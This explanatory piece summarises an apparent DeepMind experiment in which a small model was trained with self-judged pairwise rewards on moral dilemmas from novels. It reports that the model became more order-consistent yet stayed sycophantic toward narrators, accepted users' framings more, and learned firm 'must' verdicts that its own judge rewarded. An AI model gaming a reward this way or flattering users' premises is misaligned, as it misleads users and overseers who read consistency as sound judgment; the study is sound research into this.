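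A consistent model can still be wrong. This matters little when people use consistency only to find answers that need a second look, but much more when developers train a model in a way that makes it consistent and take that consistency as a sign of better judgment.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* describes an experiment at Google DeepMind that shows the danger. The researchers wanted to improve a small model's moral judgment by rewarding it for good arguments, with the model acting as its own judge. Training went as follows:

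1. The model reads a dilemma from a classic novel, such as *Les Misérables*, and is assigned an ethical theory to argue from. A solver has already confirmed that, as the software encodes the dilemma, the character can fulfil either of two duties but not both.
2. The model writes eight answers.
3. The same model compares every pair of answers in both orders, which takes 56 comparisons. If its preference depends on the order, the pair counts as a tie.
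4. Answers that win more comparisons earn a higher reward, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like them.

The researchers then tested the model on other moral questions.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sided with the narrator whichever party told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
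| Accepted the framing of a request for advice | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picked the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

After training, the model's verdicts depended much less on the order of the options. But it still agreed with whoever was telling the story almost half the time, questioned people's assumptions less often, and got worse at the only task with a reference answer. If the researchers had checked only the effect of order, they would have concluded that the training had worked.

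After training, the model used words of necessity, such as "must" and "should", more often, and words such as "because" and "though" less often. Of all the stylistic features the researchers tracked, words of necessity were the most strongly linked with reward. The judge evidently rewarded firm verdicts, so the model learned to give them. The researchers suggest that the easiest way to reach a firm verdict is to accept whatever premise the user supplies.

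A further test supports the conclusion that consistency is a poor substitute for accuracy. Without any training, four well-chosen examples in the prompt cut the share of verdicts that changed with the order to 2.1%, but raised the share of requests whose framing the model accepted to 29.0%.

Training made the model's moral verdicts steadier but did not make it a better judge of other people's arguments. The model compared 15,000 pairs of arguments that crowdworkers had already rated. Its preference depended on the order in which the arguments appeared for 29.9% of pairs before training and 38.5% after. On the pairs it could decide both before and after training, its agreement with the crowdworkers was 82.4% before and 82.2% after.

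The experiment used one small model and ran each version of the training once. Two variants, one with invented dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning, likewise made verdicts steadier without reducing sycophancy. No version used a separate, fixed judge, so it is unclear whether the problem came from letting the model judge itself or from rewarding argument quality at all. Nobody asked people to rate the trained model's arguments, so the arguments may have been better even though the verdicts were not.
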